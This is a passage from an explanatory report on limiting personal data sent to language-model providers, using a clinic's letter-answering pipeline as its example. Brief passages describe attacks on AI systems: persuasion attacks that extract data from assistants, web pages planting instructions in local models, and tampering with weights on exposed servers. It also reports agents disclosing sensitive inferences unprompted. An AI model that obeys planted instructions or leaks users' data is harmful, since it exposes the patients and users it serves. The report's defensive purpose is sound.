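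A pipeline can easily fail that condition. The details in a letter may identify the patient even without a name, as they could in the ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had to hand over. The drafting provider may also hold an uncoded copy of an earlier letter, or receive one through the rating button, and could match it to the coded letter. The patient number is a poor code because insurers and laboratories may know it too. A new random code for each letter is better because it does not link one letter to the next.

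The search query is the easiest case because a question about a medicine, sent from the clinic's server with no patient details, gives the search company almost no way to identify the patient. The drafting call is harder because it combines a diagnosis, a medicine and a date.

The ruling does not settle whether a controller still needs an Article 28 contract, or a transfer ground, for data that are not personal in the recipient's hands. Signing the contract anyway is safer. If one letter in a thousand still contains a name, the provider receives personal data, and the contract will already be in place.

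### What regulators have said, and enforced

Regulators have published more on training language models than on sending data to them. The EDPB's opinion of December 2024 says that a company using someone else's model should appropriately assess whether the developer trained it lawfully. In April 2025, the EDPB published a report on the privacy risks of language models that it had commissioned from an outside expert. The report describes how data flows through different ways of using a model, including rented services and agents. It offers practical advice and does not bind regulators.

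In its guidance on generative AI for EU institutions, revised in October 2025, the EDPS rejects the idea that more data necessarily give better results, though it is discussing training. In its February 2026 guidance on AI agents, the Spanish regulator holds that an organisation remains responsible for processing it delegates to an agent, and advises limiting the data an agent can access and what it keeps in memory. These positions support a field-by-field test, but none of them specifies how much context a particular call may include.

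Enforcement cases give even less direct guidance. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over its legal basis for training ChatGPT, its transparency, its age checks and its failure to report a breach. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The case was about how OpenAI built and offered its service, so neither decision shows how a regulator would judge a business customer that sent it too much personal data.

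In August 2024, the Dutch regulator reported that an employee of a general practice had entered patients' medical data into an AI chatbot against the practice's rules, and it treated this as a data breach. The clinic's pipeline, by contrast, works as designed, but in both cases an unnecessary field would reach an outside company.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One would have redefined personal data so that information did not count as personal data for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another company did. The Commission wanted to take account of the *EDPS v SRB* ruling, according to *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The EDPB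 and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion in February 2026. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

The member states dropped the new definition. Their negotiating position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing wording. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they also added an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. An earlier draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), shows how this might work. The EDPB would issue an opinion on pseudonymisation techniques and on when coding prevents a recipient from identifying people. The controller would still have to prove that it does. If a recipient passed coded data to someone able to identify the people in them,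 the data could become personal for both companies. The status of the clinic's coded letter would therefore depend on the drafting provider and on every company the letter is passed to.

In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the Council's removal of changes to core parts of the GDPR. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the Council was giving more interpretive power to the same regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. Under the Council's text, a developer who wants to know whether coded prompts are personal data would have to wait for the regulators' opinion.

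The Omnibus would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the Council's position allows training without pseudonymisation where a company has a legitimate interest, and people keep a right to object. The June draft contains a narrow exception for sensitive data, including health data, that end up in an AI system incidentally despite efforts to keep them out. It expressly excludes sensitive data that someone provides to a system in use. If that wording survives, the exception will not help a clinic that puts diagnoses into prompts.

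None of this is law as of December 2026. In March, EU leaders asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages by the end of the year, but Rudl reports that the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. In its *Ranking*, the privacy campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and the related rules on electronic communications. Until the two institutions agree and the changes take effect, the current GDPR and the Court's 2025 ruling determine what the clinic may send.

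## Reducing what each call contains

The clinic's table lets the drafting model see only three of the letter's 12 items, but nothing yet stops the orchestrator from sending all 12. Software on the clinic's server has to change each prompt before it goes out. The measures below are in the order that software would apply them. The simplest is ordinary code that copies only certain fields. Most of the others depend on a program or a model recognising personal data in prose, and most of them fail at that step.

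### Leaving fields out

Building each prompt from a list of permitted fields is safer than working from a list of fields to remove, which lets through any field that nobody thought to list. The orchestrator could do this directly if patients used a web form with separate boxes. The clinic's patients write letters, so a person or a program has to find the fields in the text first.

The typical error is to remove too much. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects answer quality on 237 real requests to ChatGPT, mostly about company business, emails and job applications. When GPT-4o-mini received the full requests, a judging model rated 88.2% of its answers at least as good as the original answers. That fell to 77.2% when the personal details were blanked out. Human reviewers agreed with the judging model only 65% to 71% of the time, so a gap of a few points means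 little, but a gap of 11 points is a real loss.

That redaction removed details whether or not the task needed them. A job application has to include the employer's name, but a reply about a blood test can leave out the patient's. Removing only the unneeded fields should reduce output quality much less.

### Replacing identifiers with codes

Sometimes a model needs a placeholder for a detail but not the detail itself, such as when it greets someone in a reply or distinguishes between two people in a letter. The software replaces each identifier with a code, keeps the list matching codes to real values on the clinic's server, and puts the real values back into the answer. With the identifiers replaced, the letter may no longer count as personal data for the provider, though it still does for the clinic.

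*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, October 2026) matches the code to the kind of data. For account numbers and birth dates, it uses encryption that keeps the format, so a tool that expects nine digits still gets nine digits. Very short values, such as a three-digit credit score, have too few possibilities to encrypt this way, so the code is longer than the original and a tool may reject it. Each name or address always gets the same substitute. This keeps a text coherent, but the clinic would need a new key for each letter to prevent its letters from being linked to each other.

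If the software restores the names before the logging service stores the reply, or before a staff member presses the rating button, the names still leave the organization.

Codes also protect only what the software finds. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran a detector on simulated agent traffic containing 3,262 known protected values. The detector combined fixed rules with name-recognition models.

| Kind of data | Share the detector found |
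|---|---|
| Names, addresses and amounts | 85.0% |
| Identifiers with a fixed format, such as account numbers and birth dates | 65.1% |
| Facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as diagnoses | 36.0% |
| All | 62.9% |

Detection also depends on where the data appears. The detector found 85.3% of the fixed-format identifiers in messages between agents but only 39.2% of those in tool arguments, where values appear without a surrounding sentence. Adding one rule for local phone numbers raised their detection rate from 19.6% to 99.3%, so the clinic should write a rule for its own patient numbers. For diagnoses, the researchers added a language model that reads for meaning. It recognised 39 of 40 sampled cases and raised no false alarms on 20 others, which is promising, but the test was small.

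*Multi-Agent Firewall Architecture for Privacy Protection of Sensitive Data* (García Cuesta, Mateo Torrejón and Sánchez-Macián, July 2026) describes a design that combines the same two kinds of detector. A browser extension and a proxy (a server through which all traffic passes) intercept both what staff type into a chatbot and what programs send. An organisation can choose how deeply to check, but deeper checks cost more and take longer. The best configuration reached an F1 score of 94.93%. F1 combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. The score is not comparable with the 62.9% above, which measures only the share of real cases found and comes from different text. If an outside company runs the language model in such a firewall, that company receives everything the firewall was meant to hold back.

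### Giving less precise values

When a model needs only some of the information in a field, the software can send a less specific version, such as an age band instead of a birth date. That version still has to be specific enough to answer the question. For example, "takes a medicine" is too vague for a question about metformin.

Generalising works well against an outsider who tries to persuade an assistant to disclose data, because the assistant never holds the exact value. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), generalising cut the success rate of such attacks from 88.51% to 29.33%. A separate filter that stripped persuasive language from the outsider's messages cut it to 20.67% alone and to 7.77% when combined with generalising. The assistant did its tasks as well as before or better.

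Replacing a fact in free text with vaguer wording is harder to get right. When Ogundoyin and Ikram had a model rewrite "pending harassment lawsuit" as "a pending legal matter", their detector still counted it as a disclosure. Some rewrites repeated the protected words, and a search for those words caught most of these. An automatic score for how well the text kept its meaning was 69.1% for facts of this kind and 91.6% for format-preserving codes. The score is a crude guide, since it gave plain redaction 99.3%.

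### Filtering by recipient

Filtering should depend on the recipient, because a diagnosis that the drafting provider needs is a leak if it reaches the search company. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter, RECONS, detects a protected value, looks up whether the recipient may have it, and changes it only if the recipient may not. They compared RECONS with the open-source tool Presidio and with redacting everything detected, using 405 scenarios from *AgentLeak* with two to ten agents.

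| Method | Unauthorised values that still got through | Authorised values that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Redaction of everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

The filter leaks about as much as plain redaction but lets through most of what the recipients were entitled to. The right-hand column needs caution, though, because all the authorised values come from only 10 of the 405 scenarios, and the 0.0% for a system with no filter makes little sense when such a system removes nothing.

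Knowing the recipient also contributed less than the headline result suggests. With one list of permitted fields for all recipients instead, 29.81% of unauthorised values got through and every authorised one arrived. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a list at all, like the clinic's table. The detector had never flagged 95.5% of the values that RECONS let through. Of the facts that are sensitive by meaning, 55.7% reached someone who should not have had them.

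Another approach uses models to identify private information. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) splits the work among three models: one extracts the facts from a text, one marks each as private or public, and one writes the result. In ConfAIde, one of the paper's benchmarks, people discuss a secret about a colleague who joins the meeting later. The summary has to leave out the secret and keep the public facts.

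With GPT-4o, the three-model version leaked the secret in 5.0% of cases on ConfAIde, compared with 23.0% for a single model. However, the share of summaries missing some of the public information rose from 12% to 20%. A single model that reasoned step by step leaked the secret in only 2.0% of cases but left out public information in 32.5%. On PrivacyLens, which tests agents that send messages on a user's behalf, the three-model version cut GPT-4o's leakage by 19%.

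A mistake early in such a chain carries through to the end. In one variant, the writing model never saw the transcript and received only what the checker had approved as public. The secret still appeared in 15.0% of summaries, so the checker must have let it through. The margins of error are wide, up to about seven points, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The first two models have to read the whole text, so the clinic would have to run them on its own server.

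### Restricting shared memory

Filtering messages achieves little if the recipient can read the same data in a shared store. Giving each agent its own memory fixes this, as does attaching a list of permitted readers and an expiry date to every shared entry.

Ogundoyin and Ikram's comparison of two frameworks suggests that leaks depend on how agents share information. In a hierarchy of seven agents running on AutoGen, where agents pass information by message, a protected value reached an agent that should not have had it in 34.0% of runs when that agent was directly connected to the one holding the value. The rate was 2.8% when another agent stood between them. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read, and its rates were 55.9% with a direct connection and 60.3% with an agent in between, so the extra agent gave no protection. The researchers think the shared state is the likely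 reason, but the frameworks also differ in other ways.

Restricting access can hurt the answers. In *1-2-3 Check*, hiding the transcript from the writing model in a two-model version with Llama 3.1 70B cut leaks from 6.0% to 0.5%, but raised the share of summaries that left out public information from 20% to 47%. With GPT-4o, the same change barely affected either measure, so the loss in quality depends heavily on the model.

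### Letting a local model write the outside prompt

The last measure puts a small local model between the user and the outside model. In PAPILLON, the local model rewrites the user's request as a new prompt without the personal details. For example, it turned an application to a named company into a request for a formal email to the human resources department of "a company". The outside model answers the new prompt, and the local model uses that answer and the original request to write the final reply.

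| Set-up | Answers rated at least as good as the original | Private details sent out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full request | 88.2% | 100% |
| PAPILLON with Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 81.5% | None |
| GPT-4o-mini, details blanked out | 77.2% | None |

The combination recovers most of the quality that redaction loses, but it is only four points better than the small model alone, which sends nothing to an outside service. An organisation should therefore check whether it needs the outside model for the task. *Need to Know* (2026), which covers a later system of the same kind, uses an all-local run as its baseline for answer quality. All the models in the table are from 2024, so the gaps may differ now.

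The 7.5% covers details that people state explicitly, such as names and companies. Li, Raghuram and colleagues note that medical conditions are harder to extract, and those are what the clinic worries about most. Results also vary with the local model. Mistral Small gave answers as good as Llama 3.1 8B's but sent out 27.4% of the details, because it protected nationalities and company names less well than people's names. Some rewritten prompts were too vague to be useful, and others drifted from the request, such as one that asked about cheap transport when the user had wanted an email rewritten. The outside provider's bill for the whole test rose from $0.063 to $0.076 because the answers got longer.

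Later work tries to make the rewriting more consistent. *PrivScope* (2026) compared five local models and found that simply instructing one to clean up a text is brittle, because the result depends on how that model writes. Its method splits the outgoing text into units, scores each for whether the outside model needs it, and makes the unneeded units more general. *Privacy-R1* (2025) trains a policy that sends sensitive parts of a request to the local model and the rest outside. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) points out that the local model could also be more selective about when to consult the outside model.

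Some designs have a local model and a cloud model write an answer together, word by word. The sensitive text stays on the local side, but the local model's choices depend on that text, so they can reveal parts of it. On medical test data, *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) found that an observer on the cloud side could reconstruct about 40% of the words in the private text.

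### How harmless details combine

These measures mostly check one value at a time, but a value that is harmless alone can be revealing next to another. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three agents in a company. One matches customer numbers to names, another matches them to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. Someone who asks all three learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and has no diagnosed heart condition. They can infer that John is probably worried about his heart, though none of the agents holds that information.

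The researchers built 119 scenarios of this kind and had one agent question the others. They gave the questioning agent a correct plan, so the results are close to the worst case. Answering agents that only reasoned step by step about each question blocked 31.1% of the sensitive inferences when running on Qwen3-32B and 70.5% when running on GPT-5. Agents that guessed at the questioner's intentions blocked far more, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro this cut the success rate of harmless requests from 65.9% to 52.9%.

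The best balance came from agents that pooled their records of earlier questions and voted on each request, refusing it if any agent objected. They blocked 86% to 90% of harmful requests on all three models, and harmless requests succeeded slightly more often than with step-by-step reasoning alone. In a pipeline with outside models, pooling would give the whole history to every company whose model votes, so it is safer to run the vote on the organisation's own server.

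An assistant can leak sensitive information even when nobody is trying to extract it. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, describe an assistant that compiles an expense report for a user's manager. The assistant sees a restaurant bill, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. It then mentions in the report that the user may be looking for another job.

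The TOP-Bench benchmark has 1,000 invented cases in which several tool results together support a sensitive conclusion that no single result supports. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion needed two tool results to 93.4% when it needed five. Instructions to disclose only what the task required barely helped models with reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, the disclosure rate was still 69.8% under the best instruction. Training one model on safer answers lowered its rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of cases.

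The researchers planted the fragments, so these figures do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for it in traffic without planted fragments. In 179,098 tests, they checked whether someone could work out a withheld value from one channel, from two channels together, or from what two agents had seen between them. A judging model flagged 550 cases, and a manual check rejected all of them. Matching fragments seem to be rare in those scenarios, but a model that receives them will usually draw the conclusion and state it.

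In TOP-Bench, a filter that removes whatever the task does not need could catch many of the fragments, since the cases pair each fragment with separate content that the task does need. Removing only sensitive values would let every fragment through, because none is sensitive alone.

#### Why a limit for each model is not enough

A developer might try to solve this by setting a limit on how much each model may reveal. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, published in March, analyse a chain of *n* models in which each has its own secret and sees the previous model's output. They measure leakage as mutual information, written *I*, which is how much knowing an output reduces someone's uncertainty about a secret. If the output *O*ᵢ of model *i* reveals at most *ε*ᵢ about its own secret *S*ᵢ, then the final output satisfies

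*I*(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹*ε*₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²*ε*₂ + … + *ε*ₙ

So three models that each stay within *ε* have a combined limit of 7*ε*, and the earliest model counts most. This is an upper bound, and real chains may leak less. The doubling is unnecessary because, under the same assumptions, the last output can reveal at most *ε*ₙ about its own model's secret, plus whatever the previous output already carried. Applying the same reasoning to each earlier model gives the sum of the limits, which is 3*ε* for three models. A chain that passes everything along can reach that sum, so the chain can exceed *ε* even when every model stays within it.

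The situation is worse when the secrets are related or someone sees more than the final output, because the theorem covers neither case. Suppose one call includes the fact that a patient came on a Tuesday, and another the fact that the clinic sees diabetes patients on Tuesdays. Neither call alone reveals anything about the diagnosis, so both meet a limit of zero, but a logging service that stores both can infer the diagnosis.

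Asif and Amiri also measured leakage in chains of small models answering medical exam questions. With Llama 7B, average leakage per model rose from 0.49 in chains of two models to 1.05 in chains of five. These averages are a different quantity from the one in the formula, so they do not test the theorem. Adding a training penalty on leakage cut them to 0.06 and 0.14 but lowered the share of correct answers by six points. This method requires retraining the models, which is not possible with most rented ones.

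### The clinic's letter before and after

The drafting provider currently receives a letter like this invented one:

> Dear Dr Lindqvist, I am Marta Oravec, born 14 March 1957, patient number 40718, insurance number 55-2093. I last saw you on 2 September about my type 2 diabetes. Is my next blood test due, and should I take my metformin that morning? My brother Pavel will drive me, but not on a weekday, as he is captain of the ferry. I live at 12 Harbour Lane. My number is 555 0142 and my email is marta@example.org.

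After treatment, the drafting call contains this:

> A patient with type 2 diabetes takes metformin and is due for a routine blood test. Write a reply that tells the patient the test is due and explains whether to take the medicine that morning. Begin with [GREETING] and end with [SIGNATURE].

The word "due" replaces the appointment date. A local model or a member of staff has restated the questions in standard wording. The server fills in the greeting and signature after the last outside call. The provider gets two of the 12 items, the diagnosis and the medicine.

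The ferry is the detail most likely to be missed, because a detector that looks for names and numbers would not flag "her brother is captain of the ferry". In a small town, that remark identifies the patient as surely as her name. A staff member should therefore read a sample of outgoing prompts for similar remarks.

The provider may also be able to identify a patient from information outside the text. It may still hold an untreated letter, and it sees when each request arrives and perhaps the clinic's account it came from. The account narrows the patient down to the people that clinic treats. Thousands of people may fit "type 2 diabetes and metformin", but a rare disease could leave only one. Editing the prompt cannot hide the account, but a router that buys from the provider under its own account can. The router then knows which clinic sent the text.

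## Running models locally or in protected hardware

Even after the text is treated, the drafting call reveals to an outside company that somebody has type 2 diabetes, and the clinic still relies on its software to catch every remark like the one about the ferry. An organisation that finds this too risky can run a model on its own machines, rent a machine that no other customer uses, or buy answers from a provider that uses confidential computing, which runs code in hardware-protected memory designed so that the machine's operator can't read it.

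### Which copies disappear

The clinic's inventory listed ten copies of each letter. The table shows what happens to those copies if the clinic moves the drafting and checking models and changes nothing else.

| Set-up | What happens to the ten copies | Copies that outside companies can still read |
|---|---|---|
| Own machines | The six at the router, the drafting provider and the checking company disappear | 4 (search 1, logging 3) |
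| Rented machine | The same six disappear, but the hosting company receives three new ones, one for each model call | 7 (search 1, logging 3, host 3) |
| Confidential computing | The clinic still sends all ten, but five reach the router and the model companies in encrypted form | 5 (search 1, logging 3, rating 1) |

The rented machine is usually safer than the original pipeline, although it looks worst in this count. The hosting company supplies hardware and doesn't need the text, so it has less reason than an inference provider to store it. But the hosting company's technicians control the machine, and any prompts that the clinic's software writes to disk stay there until the clinic deletes them.

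The third row assumes the clinic's own software encrypts each prompt for the protected machine. If the router encrypts the prompts instead, it can read its two copies, and the total rises to seven.

None of the three set-ups affects the search company or the logging service. Keeping the logs on the clinic's own server removes three copies from every row, which leaves only one search query in the first row.

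Some smaller data flows are easy to miss. Programs that check for updates often send usage statistics too, and a crash report can contain the text the program was processing. Software for local models may also offer remote ones. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* points out that Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, has a cloud mode that moves the processing elsewhere. The inventory needs a separate row for any maintenance firm with remote access to the clinic's server and for any company that stores the server's backups. The clinic's own administrators can read everything on the machine, so the clinic should record who logs in.

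### How far local models lag behind

An organisation can run a model itself only if it can get the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Makers of open-weight models publish them, while makers of closed models such as Claude and GPT-6 keep them private.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight and closed models on 3 December by finding when a closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined benchmark. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

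Other measurements give a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated an average lag of four months since January 2026. In its *Open-weight models*, the lag is six to seven months for cybersecurity tasks and about seven months for understanding photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, because private benchmarks show a larger one. It also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, since private testers often use open models through third-party providers, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

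A lag of a few months would hardly matter for letters about blood tests. Hardware is a bigger problem, because the best open-weight models don't fit on a machine that a clinic would buy. Mistral Large 4, for example, needs a server with eight GPUs (graphics processors) and more than a terabyte of GPU memory, according to Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026).

aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from a benchmarking project at the research centre imec, measured the difference on 64 coding tasks in July. A model small enough for one GPU solved about a third of them. Claude Opus 4.8, the closed model in the comparison, solved 40, and so did the open-weight GLM-5.2 on an eight-GPU server. Kimi K3 did better than both, solving 86.4%, but it needed an even larger server and took about eight times as long as the Claude set-up. Some of the tasks may have been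 in its training data. An organisation should therefore test the model that fits its hardware on its own tasks, since a score for the best open-weight model says little about the smaller ones.

### What it costs

The comparison below assumes the clinic answers 1,000 letters a month and each letter takes 10,000 tokens over the three calls, for a total of 10 million tokens a month. It assumes an outside service charges $5 per million tokens, though prices vary widely between models. It spreads the price of a bought machine over three years and assumes the machine draws 200 watts, with electricity at $0.30 per kilowatt-hour.

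The bought machine is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that costs $6,950 and is the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for self-hosting. The rented one is an H100, a common data-centre GPU. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). One marketplace listing was $2.73 (Mills, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, 2026).

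| Set-up | Calculation | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Outside provider | 10 million tokens at $5 per million | $50 |
| One H100, rented for an hour each working day | 22 hours × $2.74 | $60 |
| One DGX Spark, bought | $6,950 ÷ 36, plus $44 for electricity | $237 |
| One H100, rented all month | 730 hours × $2.74 | $2,000 |
| Eight H100s, rented all month | 8 × 730 hours × $2.74 | $16,000 |

The last row is a minimum for a top open-weight model, because eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes of memory in total and the larger GPUs cost more.

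Staff time can easily cost more than the hardware. Ten hours of maintenance a month at $60 an hour would add $600 to every row except the first. The Spark would then cost $837 a month, and the outside provider would be cheaper until the clinic handled almost 17,000 letters a month.

Most of the remaining cost comes from idle hours. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of self-hosting on rented GPUs at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens, but only if the GPUs are always busy. The clinic's GPUs would be idle for most of the month. Renting by the hour avoids paying for idle time, but someone has to automate starting the machine and wiping it afterwards.

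The financial case for buying hardware to run models locally has weakened. Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) reports that hosted model prices held steady or fell while local hardware prices nearly doubled.

Privacy is therefore a better reason than cost to run a model locally. Ellis (2026), in *How and Why We Bought 4x DGX Sparks*, gives privacy as the reason a small software firm bought its own machines. The firm uses AI on customers' unredacted diagnostic files, which it may not share with anyone. It bought two machines, then two more because the larger models didn't fit on two. Ellis calls the second purchase "painful and hard to justify", but argues that zero data retention doesn't make owned machines unnecessary, because sharing data with another company is still sharing, whatever the company promises. The GDPR is less strict, since it lets the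 clinic use processors under a proper contract. Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

### New risks of running a model

An organisation that runs its own model has to do the security work that a provider's staff would otherwise do, and it loses the provider's monitoring for misuse. Many do this work badly. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet in September. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires callers to present credentials before the server handles a request.

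The main limit of this count is that it measures exposure and doesn't show how many servers anyone misused. One organisation can have many endpoints, and some may be empty test machines. An application can also have its own login page instead of a gate, so the other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone. Mysterium VPN also sells a product for protecting connections.

Other counts differ a great deal, depending on which software the researchers looked for and what they treated as protection:

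- The Hacker News (2026) reported 175,000 publicly reachable Ollama servers in January.
- LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 Ollama servers in February that required no authentication at all.
- Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, found that 1,652 of more than 5,200 exposed Ollama servers had no authentication. For Open WebUI, a chat interface, the figure was 24 of more than 12,000.

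The contrast in Marr's numbers suggests the software's default settings matter a lot. Ollama has no authentication of its own, and LeakIX says Ollama's maintainers don't plan to add any.

Anyone who can reach an unprotected server can use the model at the owner's expense, and criminals already resell access to such servers. An outsider can also delete models or add new ones with different standing instructions, according to *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, and the owner might not notice. LeakIX adds that outsiders can sometimes copy a model that the owner has trained further. If the clinic had trained one on old letters, parts of those letters might leak with it. The usual remedy is to accept requests only from the same computer, or to put the server behind a private network or a login.

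Keeping the server off the internet is not always enough. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, August 2026) described a flaw in one Windows set-up that could let a web page plant lasting instructions in a local model. The hardware is a possible target too. Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) reports that an attacker who compromised a single component of an AI system could change the model's weights.

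### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to let customers check a provider's promise of zero data retention. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how providers use it for language models. The steps are roughly these:

1. The provider publishes the source code of the software that will handle prompts, together with a fingerprint of the finished program. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the program, and any change to the program changes it.
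2. When the protected machine starts, the hardware calculates the fingerprint of the software it is loading. It then signs a certificate, called an attestation, that contains the fingerprint.
3. The customer's software requests the certificate, checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, and compares the fingerprint with the published one. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
4. It encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can decrypt it. A router can pass the prompt on but can't read it.
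5. The machine decrypts the prompt inside its protected memory. The hardware keeps that memory encrypted, so the provider's administrators can't read it from outside. The model produces an answer, which the machine encrypts before sending it back.

Public logs keep old certificates, so an auditor can check later which code ran on a given day.

A matching certificate shows that the machine is running the published code, but not that the code is free of mistakes or where the machine is. Location matters because some attacks require physical access. After one such attack became public in October 2025, Phala, a provider that sells only confidential inference, announced work on a standard way to verify a machine's location.

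These services also don't remove the gap in ability between open and closed models, because NEAR AI, for example, runs open models in its protected machines. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference, so customers may later get closed models this way. *Confidential Inference Systems* (June 2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, gives design principles for such systems.

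### Where the protection fell short

In November, an attacker used two software flaws to run code inside one of NEAR AI's protected machines. One flaw was in SGLang, the open-source program that serves the models, and the other was in NEAR AI's own proxy. The attacker needed no physical access and no control over the hardware. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on 8 November the attacker could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. The attacker also took account details of about 100 users, and the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents that ran outside the protected hardware.

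NEAR AI has since fixed the SGLang flaw on all its servers and replaced its credentials. It concedes in its report that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the protected environment. A volunteer reviewer had pointed out in August that SGLang's control functions required no password, but had missed the two flaws.

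The Phala server that an attacker took over in November was running in a developer mode that bypassed the hardware protection. According to Miller, the attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the hardware didn't protect. Miller thinks the hardware would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Somebody had already reported similar problems with production traffic at Phala. Miller also says Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed, and OpenRouter's public figures show no traffic to Phala after 11 November.

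Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes the company's second incident of the year. On 1 June, an attacker used a bug in Phala's cloud service to change other customers' protected machines. This exposed secrets stored on those machines, although the hardware and certificates worked correctly. Phala fixed the bug and undid the changes.

**WhatsApp.** Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports a flaw that auditors found before any known attack used it. The fingerprint did not cover some of the settings passed to the protected machine. A malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those settings to run code that recorded every message, and the certificate would still have looked valid. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain.

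The company Venice resells confidential inference. In November, a researcher reported that Venice's server could swap the key that encrypts the answers, so an insider or intruder could have read them. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

In all four cases the weak point was in the software or settings around the protected memory. A customer therefore needs to know who has examined that software. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice, a 2025 review of a component all three use.

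### Weaknesses in the chips

Researchers have also attacked the protected memory itself in the laboratory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) covers an attack from September, and its *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers two from November.

| Attack | Chips | Access the attacker needs | Effect |
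|---|---|---|---|
| DDRop | Intel and AMD | Control of the server's software, and a brief visit to the machine to insert a small circuit board | On Intel chips, reading and changing protected memory, and passing off a malicious machine as a trusted one |
| Mior | AMD | Control of the software that runs the virtual machines and of the server's start-up firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card | Reading and changing protected memory, and faking the certificate |
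| Skyfall | AMD | Control of the software that runs the virtual machines | Reading some protected data, including a disk-encryption key |

AMD has issued fixes for Mior and Skyfall, both dated 12 August. Server makers have to build them into their own updates, and AMD planned to supply the firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so some providers may still be waiting for the Mior update. DDRop exploits a design gap in the processor, which checks that memory is encrypted but not that it holds the latest data. A provider can reduce that risk by restricting physical access to its machines.

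All three attacks require the control over a server that a provider's own staff have, or that an intruder has after taking it over. Confidential computing is supposed to keep these people out, so the attacks are serious. But the operator of an ordinary server can read its memory without any special attack, so a protected machine is still harder to spy on.

### Choosing a set-up

A fourth option is to send a reduced prompt to an ordinary provider, as described in the previous section. This will be good enough for many organisations.

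| | Own machine | Rented machine | Confidential computing | Reduced prompt to an ordinary provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Data that no outsider may hold | Data that a hosting company may hold under contract | Data that a provider may process but its staff should not read | Data that would do little harm if someone read it |
| Volume | Steady use, or little enough for one small machine | Work that can wait for a daily batch | Any | Any |
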